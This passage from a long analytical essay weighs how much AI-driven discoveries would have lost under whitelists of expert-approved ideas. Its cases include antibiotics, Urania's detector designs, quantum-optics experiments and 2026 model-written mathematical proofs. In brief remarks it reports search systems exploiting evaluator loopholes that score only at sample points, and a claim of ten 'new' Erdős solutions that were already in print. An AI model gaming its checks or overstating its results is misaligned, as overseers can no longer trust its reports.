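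None of these results shows that a compound can cure a person. No human trial of halicin, abaucin, NG1 or DN1 is publicly known. In AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025), Collins said his group was working with Phare Bio, a nonprofit he co-founded, on preclinical development of the best candidates. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* still described NG1 and DN1 as potential treatments, based on mouse data. The lack of trials is only weak evidence against the compounds, because companies earn little from new antibiotics and have largely stopped developing them.

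Later laboratory tests of halicin also gave mixed results. *Halicin: A New Approach to Antibacterial Therapy*, a Moroccan study from 2025, found that it took 16 micrograms per millilitre to stop one strain of *E. coli*, eight times what Stokes and colleagues had needed for another. A standard strain of *S. aureus* took 32, whereas 8 had been enough for the same strain at the start of the 90-day study. The evidence on resistance conflicts. Stokes and colleagues found no resistance in *E. coli* after 30 days, and the veterinary study *Halicin: A New Horizon in Antibacterial Therapy* found none in *E. coli* or *S. aureus* after 40 rounds of growth, but the 90-day study suggests that resistance can develop but takes longer.

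A compound can kill bacteria in a dish in a new way and still fail as a medicine. In 2026, researchers found manikomycin in a soil bacterium. It attacks a part of the bacterial ribosome that no other known molecule targets, but it does not stay in the bloodstream long enough to work well in animals or people, as its discoverers explain in UIC Today's *New antibiotic attacks bacteria in never-before-seen way*.

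### Would a list have excluded halicin?

A list of approved antibiotic classes would have excluded halicin if it had listed nitrofurans and metronidazole's class separately. A broader entry, such as "five-atom rings with a nitro group", would have included it. The review that compared halicin with these drugs was published after halicin's discovery, so it isn't evidence that experts would have written such a broad entry beforehand.

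A list of mechanisms might have been more permissive. Stokes and colleagues compare halicin's effect on the membrane with that of daptomycin, an existing antibiotic, citing a 2013 paper. A list that included "drugs that collapse the acidity difference" would pass the date check and allow halicin, if its owners accepted an unfamiliar molecule with a known effect.

A whitelist of compounds already studied in people or animals would clearly have included halicin. The search that found halicin was limited to the Drug Repurposing Hub, which was close to such a list. For that list, the share lost is 0. But the whitelist would have given limited protection, because halicin had not reached human trials as a diabetes drug and it blocks a human enzyme, which is why researchers were first interested in it. The same list would have excluded NG1 and DN1, because nobody had made them before.

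The share of the improvement that a whitelist of antibiotic classes would have lost depends on which bacteria we count. Plenty of listed antibiotics kill ordinary *E. coli*, the bacterium the network was trained on, so the loss there would have been small or nil. The usual antibiotics fail against the resistant strain in the mouse wounds, so the loss there might have been close to 100%. The *C. difficile* experiment also suggests a loss of 100% if metronidazole was the best drug on the list, but only four mice received halicin, and the team did not test vancomycin, the other standard treatment. DN1 offered hardly any improvement to lose, since fusidic acid, an antibiotic already in use, worked about as well in the same mice.

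Novelty is useful here in a way it was not in Go, because an antibiotic unlike the others is more likely to work on bacteria resistant to existing ones. For this reason, the researchers set similarity limits that excluded everything close to a known antibiotic, almost the exact opposite of the whitelist we are testing. Nobody told AlphaGo to avoid familiar moves. Because the researchers selected for novelty, halicin's distance from other antibiotics is poor evidence that AI systems drift away from experts' lists by themselves. Better evidence of the network's contribution is that eight of the 23 ZINC15 molecules worked even though the team had deliberately chosen ones unlike known antibiotics.

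Manikomycin shows that a familiar way of searching can produce an unfamiliar result. Its discoverers screened *Streptomyces rimosus*, a species that already supplied the common antibiotic oxytetracycline, for compounds it makes in small amounts. A list of approved ways to attack the ribosome would have excluded manikomycin, even though a list of approved research methods would have allowed the search that found it.

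Medicine already has a whitelist at the treatment stage. Researchers may look for any molecule, but doctors can generally give patients only approved drugs, with exceptions for people who have run out of options. The American start-up Radical Numerics used such an exception in 2026 to treat a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection, according to IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* The treatment was a mixture of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. After the available natural phages had failed, an AI model redesigned the protein that one known phage uses to attach to its target.

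The mixture eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. A whitelist of natural phages would have excluded it, though doctors already used engineered phages when no natural one worked, according to The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus*. The company has not disclosed what happened to the patient, so it is unknown whether the mixture helped.

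## Computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors and quantum experiments

Testing a new kind of gravitational-wave detector would take much longer than testing a possible antibiotic on bacteria, which a laboratory can do within days. Construction of the American observatory LIGO began in 1994, and it made the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Physicists who use computers to look for better designs therefore judge them by simulation. Some of them have used similar programs to design quantum experiments small enough to build on a table.

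### How LIGO detects a wave

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that direction. Each of LIGO's two detectors is a Michelson interferometer, shaped like an L with arms 4 kilometres long. A half-transparent mirror at the corner, called a beamsplitter, sends laser light down both arms, and other mirrors send it back to the corner, where the two beams meet. Engineers adjust the distances so that the beams almost cancel on their way to a light sensor. If a wave makes one arm longer than the other, the beams cancel less well and the sensor receives more light.

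The strength of a gravitational wave is its strain, the change in the length of a detector's arm divided by that length. A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes a 4-kilometre arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. A detector's sensitivity is its noise divided by its response to strain, which is roughly the weakest wave it can detect. Sensitivity varies with the wave's frequency, so physicists draw it as a curve. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same event from twice as far away, and so covers eight times the volume of space.

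Quantum mechanics causes much of the noise. Photons reach the sensor at random intervals, which matters most at high frequencies, and they push unevenly on the mirrors, which matters most at low ones. A technique called squeezing reduces one kind of randomness but increases the other. According to MIT News, since May 2023 LIGO has been using a version that works across its whole range of frequencies.

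### Turning the layout into settings

Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology led LIGO's detector optimisation team in the mid-2000s. After the first detection, he wanted to know whether a different design could do better. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes the resulting search. *Physical Review X* published the paper in 2025.

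The team estimated that ten mirrors and beamsplitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts. Each layout has continuous settings, such as distances and mirror reflectivities. No computer could tune all the layouts separately, so the team designed one large layout that contains many smaller ones. It is a square grid of cells. Each cell has either a beamsplitter or a device that sends light different ways depending on the light's direction, with a mirror on each of its four sides. Lasers and sources of squeezed light feed three edges of the grid, and the sensor is at the fourth.

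Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can change the layout gradually by changing the settings. A three-by-three grid of cells has up to 187 settings.

The search program, Urania, starts with a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random. It runs 1,000 optimisations in parallel. Each picks a design from the pool, usually a good one, changes it slightly at random, and then adjusts all the settings in whatever direction improves the score until no small adjustment helps. If the result is better, it replaces the original design. Other processes remove parts that make no difference. The whole project used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Scores stayed almost flat for long periods and then jumped when Urania reached a new strategy.

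Urania does not learn from examples, so whether it counts as AI depends partly on the definition. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* calls the method artificial intelligence in the 2023 version of its abstract and "an intelligent computational strategy" in another version.

The evaluator was Finesse, a program that physicists already used to simulate interferometers. It calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When fewer frequencies were tested, Urania produced designs that worked extremely well at those frequencies and nowhere else. AlphaEvolve exploited the same loophole with functions that looked good only at sample points. The team also limited the parts to what engineers could plausibly build. For example, distances could not exceed 4 kilometres, and mirrors had to weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms.

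### Gains over the reference design

The reference design was Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. The team tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range, so that a new design could not outperform it merely by having better settings. This tuning is close to the restricted search that the test requires, with a whitelist containing only the Voyager layout.

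The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity at any frequency for the best design in each range:

| Frequencies | Main targets | Designs that beat tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over tuned Voyager | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–5,000 Hz | all-purpose | 7 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times | 75% |
| 10–30 Hz | black holes left by the first stars | 10 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times | 35% |
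| 200–1,000 Hz | supernovae | 3 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times | 86% |
| 800–3,000 Hz | aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 39 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times | 76% |

The team gives the total as 50 designs, although the four counts add up to 59.

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Urania's score used the logarithm of sensitivity, so the share lost is the logarithm of the gain over tuned Voyager divided by the logarithm of the gain over the original. For the all-purpose design, this is log 4.2 / log 6.8, or 75%. The shares are rough because the two largest gains may occur at different frequencies. Krenn and colleagues also don't report how much computing time they spent tuning Voyager.

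The largest gain can also be much larger than the typical one. Averaged over its range, the best supernova design was only 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager, which would make detections about 3.8 times as frequent. The best design for neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. Because the number of detectable events grows with the volume of space a detector can observe, the team estimated that this design would detect nearly 69 times as many mergers.

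### What the physicists could explain

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari describes the first results as incomprehensible, with "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". One design took months to understand, and he says he would have dismissed even the team's simplified version as ridiculous if his students had brought it to him.

LIGO's laser light enters at the corner and divides between the arms. In most of the new designs the researchers examined, two lasers send light into the arms from the far ends, and the beams meet at the corner. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light leaves the two sides of the beamsplitter with opposite signs, but the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign on both sides. A mirror on one side reflects that side's light back, so that at the other side the laser light cancels and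 the signals add up. This arrangement responds to waves exactly as LIGO's does, but the all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

The all-purpose design also has a 3-kilometre cavity between the arms and the sensor, where light circulates between mirrors. The cavity helps cancel the noise caused by the uneven push of photons. When slightly more light than usual hits a mirror, the mirror moves, and the movement looks like a signal. The extra light is also part of the beam that comes back, so a sensor that measures the right mixture of the beam's brightness and timing can cancel the false signal. The right mixture depends on frequency, and the cavity adjusts it.

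Krenn and colleagues recognised this as close to an existing proposal called variational readout. Urania's version differs by sending a little of the light back into the interferometer, where its pressure acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. At 30 Hz, this makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive as it would be without the returning light.

The supernova design uses a much stronger version of the same spring effect. Light from both sides of the corner beamsplitter enters a ring that contains a 17-metre cavity with 10-gram mirrors that the beam can easily move. In the simulation, this amplifies the signal about a thousand times and the quantum noise only slightly. Krenn and colleagues call it a new generalisation of optical springs, which physicists had previously applied to LIGO's standard layout. They found the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three they present in detail.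 Simplifying it enough to explain made it half as sensitive.

Most of the collection remains unexplained. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers, though the program also rediscovered many known ones. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that people will need new tools to understand such designs. An approver who approved only designs he understood would therefore have rejected most of them, and Adhikari might have rejected them all at first sight.

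### Gains that exist only in simulation

Nobody is publicly known to have built any of these detectors, so their value depends on what the simulator includes. The main comparison includes quantum noise and laser noise but not noise from heat. The team calculated that heat in the mirror coatings would cause unacceptably high noise in the designs with short cavities, so they optimised those designs again with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The all-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Krenn and colleagues report that some designs in the collection beat Voyager even with heat and ground vibrations included.

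An error of this kind tends to favor the computer's designs over the standard layout. A search that tries enormous numbers of designs will tend to pick those whose weaknesses the simulator leaves out, whereas engineers have studied the standard layout's weaknesses for decades. The gains in the table, and the shares calculated from them, are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Adhikari's estimate is much lower. He told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10% or 15% more sensitive all along if these ideas had been available when it was built. That would have increased the volume it could observe by a third to a half. The figures do not contradict each other, because he seems to have meant adding the ideas to the real LIGO, whereas the table compares complete new designs, none of which has been built.

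Physicists can also improve a detector in a familiar way, by making it bigger. Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, started from LIGO's standard design and used a program to fit longer arms into two sites in Spain, chosen only as examples. They changed only the position, the arm length and the curvature of the mirrors. In simulations, 22-kilometre arms increased the distance at which the detector could detect merging neutron stars from 195 to 1,160 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). A whitelist of familiar layouts would have allowed this design. Such a list does the most harm when money or land limits a detector to its present size, as Urania's 4-kilometre limit did.

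Researchers in this field still usually evaluate designs by simulation. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, tuned eight detector layouts to an average error score of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser, but they too tested the results only in a simulator. Their program chose its starting points from 15,409 earlier designs, much as AlphaGo used its predictions of human moves to decide where to begin, but it was free to move away from those designs.

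### Entanglement by path identity

The quantum experiments give firmer evidence, because people have built some of them. When Mario Krenn was a student in Vienna, he and his colleagues could not find an arrangement of optical parts for an experiment their group wanted to do. According to stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*, he spent a few hours writing a program to search through combinations of the parts they had, left it running overnight, and had a working arrangement the next day.

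The group wanted to produce entangled photons, which share a quantum state that cannot be split into a separate state for each photon. One of the arrangements from the program MELVIN relied on a principle the group had not been using. Krenn told Scientific American that once they understood the solution, they could generalise it immediately. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues set out the general method in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016).

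It uses crystals that occasionally turn one photon of laser light into a pair. Suppose the first of two crystals sends one photon of its pair into path a and the other through the second crystal into path d. The second crystal sends its pair into paths c and d. A photon in path d could then have come from either crystal, and nothing about it reveals which. Its partner is therefore in paths a and c at once. Physicists write the combined state as

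(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩ / √2

where each symbol in brackets stands for a photon in that path.

Four crystals can entangle four photons in this way. Suppose the crystals feed these paths:

| Crystal | Paths | Polarisation of both photons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | horizontal |
| 2 | b and d | horizontal |
| 3 | c and d | vertical |
| 4 | a and b | vertical |

The experimenters keep only the results in which each path contains exactly one photon. If crystals 1 and 3 each produce a pair, path c gets two photons and path b gets none, and they discard that result. Only crystals 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together, put one photon in each path. Since there is no way to tell which of these happened, the four photons are in a combination of "all horizontal" and "all vertical", which is an entangled state.

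In *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019), Kysela, Erhard and colleagues implemented the method in the laboratory. In high-dimensional entanglement, each photon has more than two possible states, whereas polarisation offers only horizontal and vertical.

In 1993, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. It starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled. Krenn's student Sören Arlt asked a later program, PyTheus, for the best way to do this, and the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". PyTheus's design was simpler and used ideas from research on interference between several photons. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and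 in December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

A whitelist containing only Zeilinger's older design would have excluded the simpler new one, but researchers could still have entangled the photons.

### Does a forgotten idea count as anticipated?

A whitelist of building blocks would have allowed all of these designs, but a whitelist of complete layouts would have excluded the detectors. The exclusion depends on what counted as a layout, because Urania's grid is a single layout and Voyager is one of its settings. Feng and colleagues' program likewise started with a permitted layout and reduced the contribution of three of its branches almost to zero, leaving a simpler detector that nobody had specified.

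The whitelist of methods raises a new difficulty, because parts of the designs had been in print for years. Quanta Magazine reports that the 3-kilometre ring in one design probably applied principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had pursued experimentally. Krenn and colleagues do not use the description "Russian physicists", but they compare their 3-kilometre cavity with the variational readout in a 2001 paper by Kimble, Levin, Matsko, Thorne and Vyatchanin, which is probably the idea Quanta Magazine meant. They also trace the two-laser arrangement to a 1983 proposal by Ronald Drever.

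Both ideas belong on the list under the date check used so far, because they appeared before the discovery, for the same purpose, and in enough detail for a reader to tell what they covered. The list then permits most of the all-purpose design. The main feature it still excludes is the return of light to the interferometer, which improves sensitivity by a factor of 1.4 at 30 Hz. If the full 6.8-fold gain also occurred at 30 Hz, the share lost would fall from 75% to log 1.4 / log 6.8, or about 18%. It might fall to 0 if the list also included optical springs, which physicists had described by 2002.

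But experts write lists from what they remember and consider worth trying. Adhikari had spent years optimising LIGO, and he told Quanta Magazine that "we really needed the AI" to get so far from the accepted solution. If his team had written a list beforehand, it would probably have omitted variational readout, and the team would have lost as much as if nobody had ever thought of it. The 75% share is therefore closer to what a list based on current practice would have excluded, and the 18% share is closer to what a list based on a thorough literature search would have excluded. A literature search takes far fewer resources than 1.5 million hours of computing, though somebody would still have had to recognise which old proposals were worth including.

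Path identity differs because the older work had another purpose. Leonard Mandel's group showed in 1991 that overlapping the paths from two crystals hides which crystal a photon came from. A later review calls the idea a "sleeping beauty" in its title, *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity: The awakening of a sleeping beauty* (2021). But Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues write that nobody had yet investigated it as a way to generate entanglement. A physicist listing ways to entangle photons in 2015 could have known about the 1991 experiment and still had no reason to include path identity.

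## Mathematical proofs and a biological finding from language models in 2026

The language models that settled open mathematical conjectures in 2026 wrote proofs and could use any idea they had learned in training or could work out. Nobody defined a search space for them like those of MELVIN, which could use only the optical parts that Krenn's group had, and AlphaGo, which could play only legal moves. They also differed from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which searched for programs with high scores.

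For proofs, the whitelist of building blocks is the accepted axioms and rules of logic, which allow every valid proof and so exclude no discovery. A list of the techniques specialists normally use is much narrower. Two proofs from spring 2026 are good cases to compare with such a list because mathematicians have published their views on where the ideas came from.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point far enough from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. It has more neighbours at some longer distances. There are 12 at distance 5, because the step can be 5 along a grid line, or 3 one way and 4 the other. There are 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals 1 makes all the pairs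 at that distance exactly 1 apart.

A grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a constant, if the unit is chosen well for each grid size. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also falls towards 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof, with comments on it from each of the nine authors.

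The proof treats points as complex numbers. A grid point is a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and the step of 3 across and 4 up, shrunk by a factor of 5, is (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Erdős's construction needs many such numbers with the same denominator. The model looked for them in larger number systems called number fields, which can contain other roots besides i, such as √5. A field's degree is the number of fractions it takes to specify one of its members: two for a + bi, or four once the field also contains √5. The construction has four steps:

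1. Choose a field with many members of length 1 that share a denominator.
2. Collect all members with that denominator whose size stays below a fixed limit however one maps the field onto the plane, and plot them as points.
3. Join each point to those it reaches by adding one of the length-1 numbers. They are exactly 1 away.
4. Repeat with fields of higher and higher degree.

For a field of degree 2f, the collection has about A^f points, and each has on average B^f neighbours at distance 1. The number of pairs at distance 1 is roughly A^f × B^f, which is the number of points raised to the power 1 + log B / log A. If A and B stay the same as f grows, the exponent stays above 1. As an illustration, if A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1.

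Keeping A and B fixed requires very special fields. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite sequences of these fields, known as class field towers.

The real exponents are much smaller than 1.1. The exponent in the worked example from Alon and colleagues' version exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, then found a construction with exponent 1.014114. With that exponent, doubling the number of points gives about 1% more than twice as many pairs. Sawin's exponent is about 4% of the way from 1 to 4/3, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

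OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Another group later translated it into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the original took 18 pages and the translation 1.2 million lines. The translation was so much longer mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the original could cite.

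### Who could have listed the idea?

Sawin explains why specialists might have missed this approach. A mathematician generalising Erdős's grid would naturally pick one number field and let the size limit grow. Every field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. The model instead fixed the size limit and let the field grow.

A whitelist might have allowed only constructions in a single field. Sawin's calculation can stand in for a search restricted in this way. With only the listed constructions, the exponent still falls to 1, so all of the gain is lost.

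A list of techniques from all of mathematics would have contained the ingredients, although, as with path identity in optics, the earlier published work had a different purpose. Researchers had used class field towers to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The argument that produces many numbers of length 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used for a different question about number fields.

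Jacob Tsimerman had thought of something close to the missing step. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree, and he considered letting the degree increase, but he found that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Unlike Adhikari's team with variational readout, Tsimerman might have left the idea off a list because he had considered it and thought it was unlikely to work.

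Many specialists would have stopped even earlier, because they believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks people spent most of their effort trying to prove it. Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that a large majority of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample.

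Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, his first two hints are to look for a counterexample and, in effect, to generalise the standard construction. Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes involved small, though he doubted that this would make the rest routine. Gowers thinks the whole series would be fairly short. Any list of ways to attack a problem would include the first two hints, but a whitelist that omitted only the third would still block the proof.

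Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine authors would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as they spent reading the model's. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. She may be overestimating what the group would have found, since Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

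A second system has since taken a similar approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds they had a 22-page draft with the same central structure. The team started the run after OpenAI's announcement and already knew that a counterexample existed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Gemini would have chosen this problem or direction unprompted.

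### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers, such as 4, 6 and 9, is primitive if no member divides another. Mathematicians measure such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a, which gives about 0.324 for 4, 6 and 9. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is larger than some number x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that vanishes as x grows. This is problem 1196 on Bloom's site. The best earlier bound, by Jared Lichtman, was about 1.399.

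*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture with a method that came from an autonomous run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The method uses chains in which each number divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. Suppose a randomly chosen chain includes each number a above x with probability at least 1/(M × a log a). For the members of a primitive set, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the set's total is at most M. The hard part is finding a way to choose chains at random that makes M small.

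Earlier work had in effect used a non-random rule that always divides by the largest prime factor, taking 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The model's rule randomly divides n by a prime p or a power of p, choosing each such divisor with probability log p / log n. From 12, it divides by 2 or by 4 with a probability of about 28% each, and by 3 with about 44%. These weights come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in number theory, and always add to 1. With this rule, M is 1 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/log x.

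Lichtman, Terence Tao and the other human authors reviewed the argument and wrote the final proof. Math Inc. produced a version that Lean has checked. Alexeev and colleagues write that the method "seems to have been overlooked by the prior literature" since a 1935 paper by Erdős.

Lichtman had in effect shown that the old rule was not enough by itself, because an argument that used only that rule would also apply to a wider family of sets, whose totals can approach 1.781. His bound of 1.399 therefore needed further ideas, and a proof of the conjecture would have needed still more. If 1.399 was the best bound that a list of the field's techniques allowed, the list would have excluded the whole improvement of 0.399.

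A broader entry on the list might have allowed the proof. Alexeev and colleagues say their arguments generalise those in a 1966 paper by Lubell about collections of subsets. Lubell's paper is a closer precedent than those for the unit distance construction, because the subsets of a set of primes correspond to the divisors of their product. But nobody seems to have turned his idea into this method in the 60 years since, so an expert who knew the paper could still have left the method off a list for problem 1196.

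With further help from AI models, the authors also used the missing rule to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's own theorem that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes. Bloom is more reserved about what the unit distance proof taught geometers, because the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

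### Two conjectures out of 68

Successes like these do not show how often models fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. The two therefore fixed a set of problems in advance for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. From 652 open Erdős problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Each is important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

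Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, resolved two. The others, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
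|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts cost over $220,000, while Astra's benchmark run cost about $20,000. None of the 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures produced a result. A whitelist can lose only what an unrestricted search would have found, so at $300 per problem, even a list that excluded every successful idea would have lost two results across 68 problems.

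Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best sets previously known, the largest member was about 0.22 times 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that this ratio can be as small as one likes.

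Problem 74 is about infinite networks in which every finite part is almost two-colourable, meaning that two colours are enough to give linked points different colours once a few links are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few links must be removed. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part. Adamczewski and Bloom call this argument elementary, so a list of standard techniques might well have allowed it. But they also say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions, and that a small change in an existing method can solve a famous problem.

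After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A whitelist that excluded one argument might have allowed another. Readers can't see these alternatives in a single published proof, so a share lost of 100% based on one proof may be too high.

The benchmark itself uses a whitelist. Its proof checker accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, which stops a model from declaring the conjecture to be an axiom. The list permits a wide range of proofs but still puts the model at a disadvantage, because it must prove any standard result it needs that is missing from Lean's library, all within its budget. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

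Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and Bloom says their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A list of those techniques would have allowed these solutions. He names three clear exceptions, the unit distance problem and problems 146 and 183. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of the benchmark's calibre by August 2026. A list of approved methods might have allowed most of the solutions but excluded several of the most important.

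### OpenAI's later releases

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 solutions cannot be compared with Astra's two as a success rate, because the solvers had no common budget or limit on attempts.

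Epoch AI links to Lean proofs and papers for the benchmark problems solved in OpenAI's release. No independent review of the whole release is publicly known. Even after a proof passes a Lean check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI.

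OpenAI's most prominent claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented a proof that it can, with a version in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that about 10,000 agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it.

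Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a co-author of the 67-problem study of AlphaEvolve, said "the paper is not written for humans".

The general direction was on specialists' list, since they had been looking for flows that break down, and Martin Hairer said everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. Nobody can tell whether the decisive step was on the list until somebody can explain that step. An approver who trusted the Lean check would have accepted the proof, but not one who had to recognise the method.

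The proof's origins are also in dispute. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about them circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says it began work after hearing that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. That rumour could have helped even without details of their method, just as AlphaEvolve found better Nikodym sets once the researchers told it what size was possible.

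### Solutions already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to the news site My AI News, the solutions were already in the literature. A catalogue can list a problem as open because its editor hasn't come across the solution. Finding ten forgotten solutions is useful, but a whitelist of known solutions would have contained all of them.

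There is no publicly known count of how many later AI solutions have had the same problem, and one would be hard to make because there is no sharp line between copying and discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in a way that amounts to real research. The unit distance proof is closer to the latter, but Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. She writes that a human author who left out those references would presumably not have known the work, whereas the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

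### An enzyme system with two histories

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, claimed a discovery in biology on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked 20 leads from over 200,000 genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene was for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and the other was for an unknown protein.

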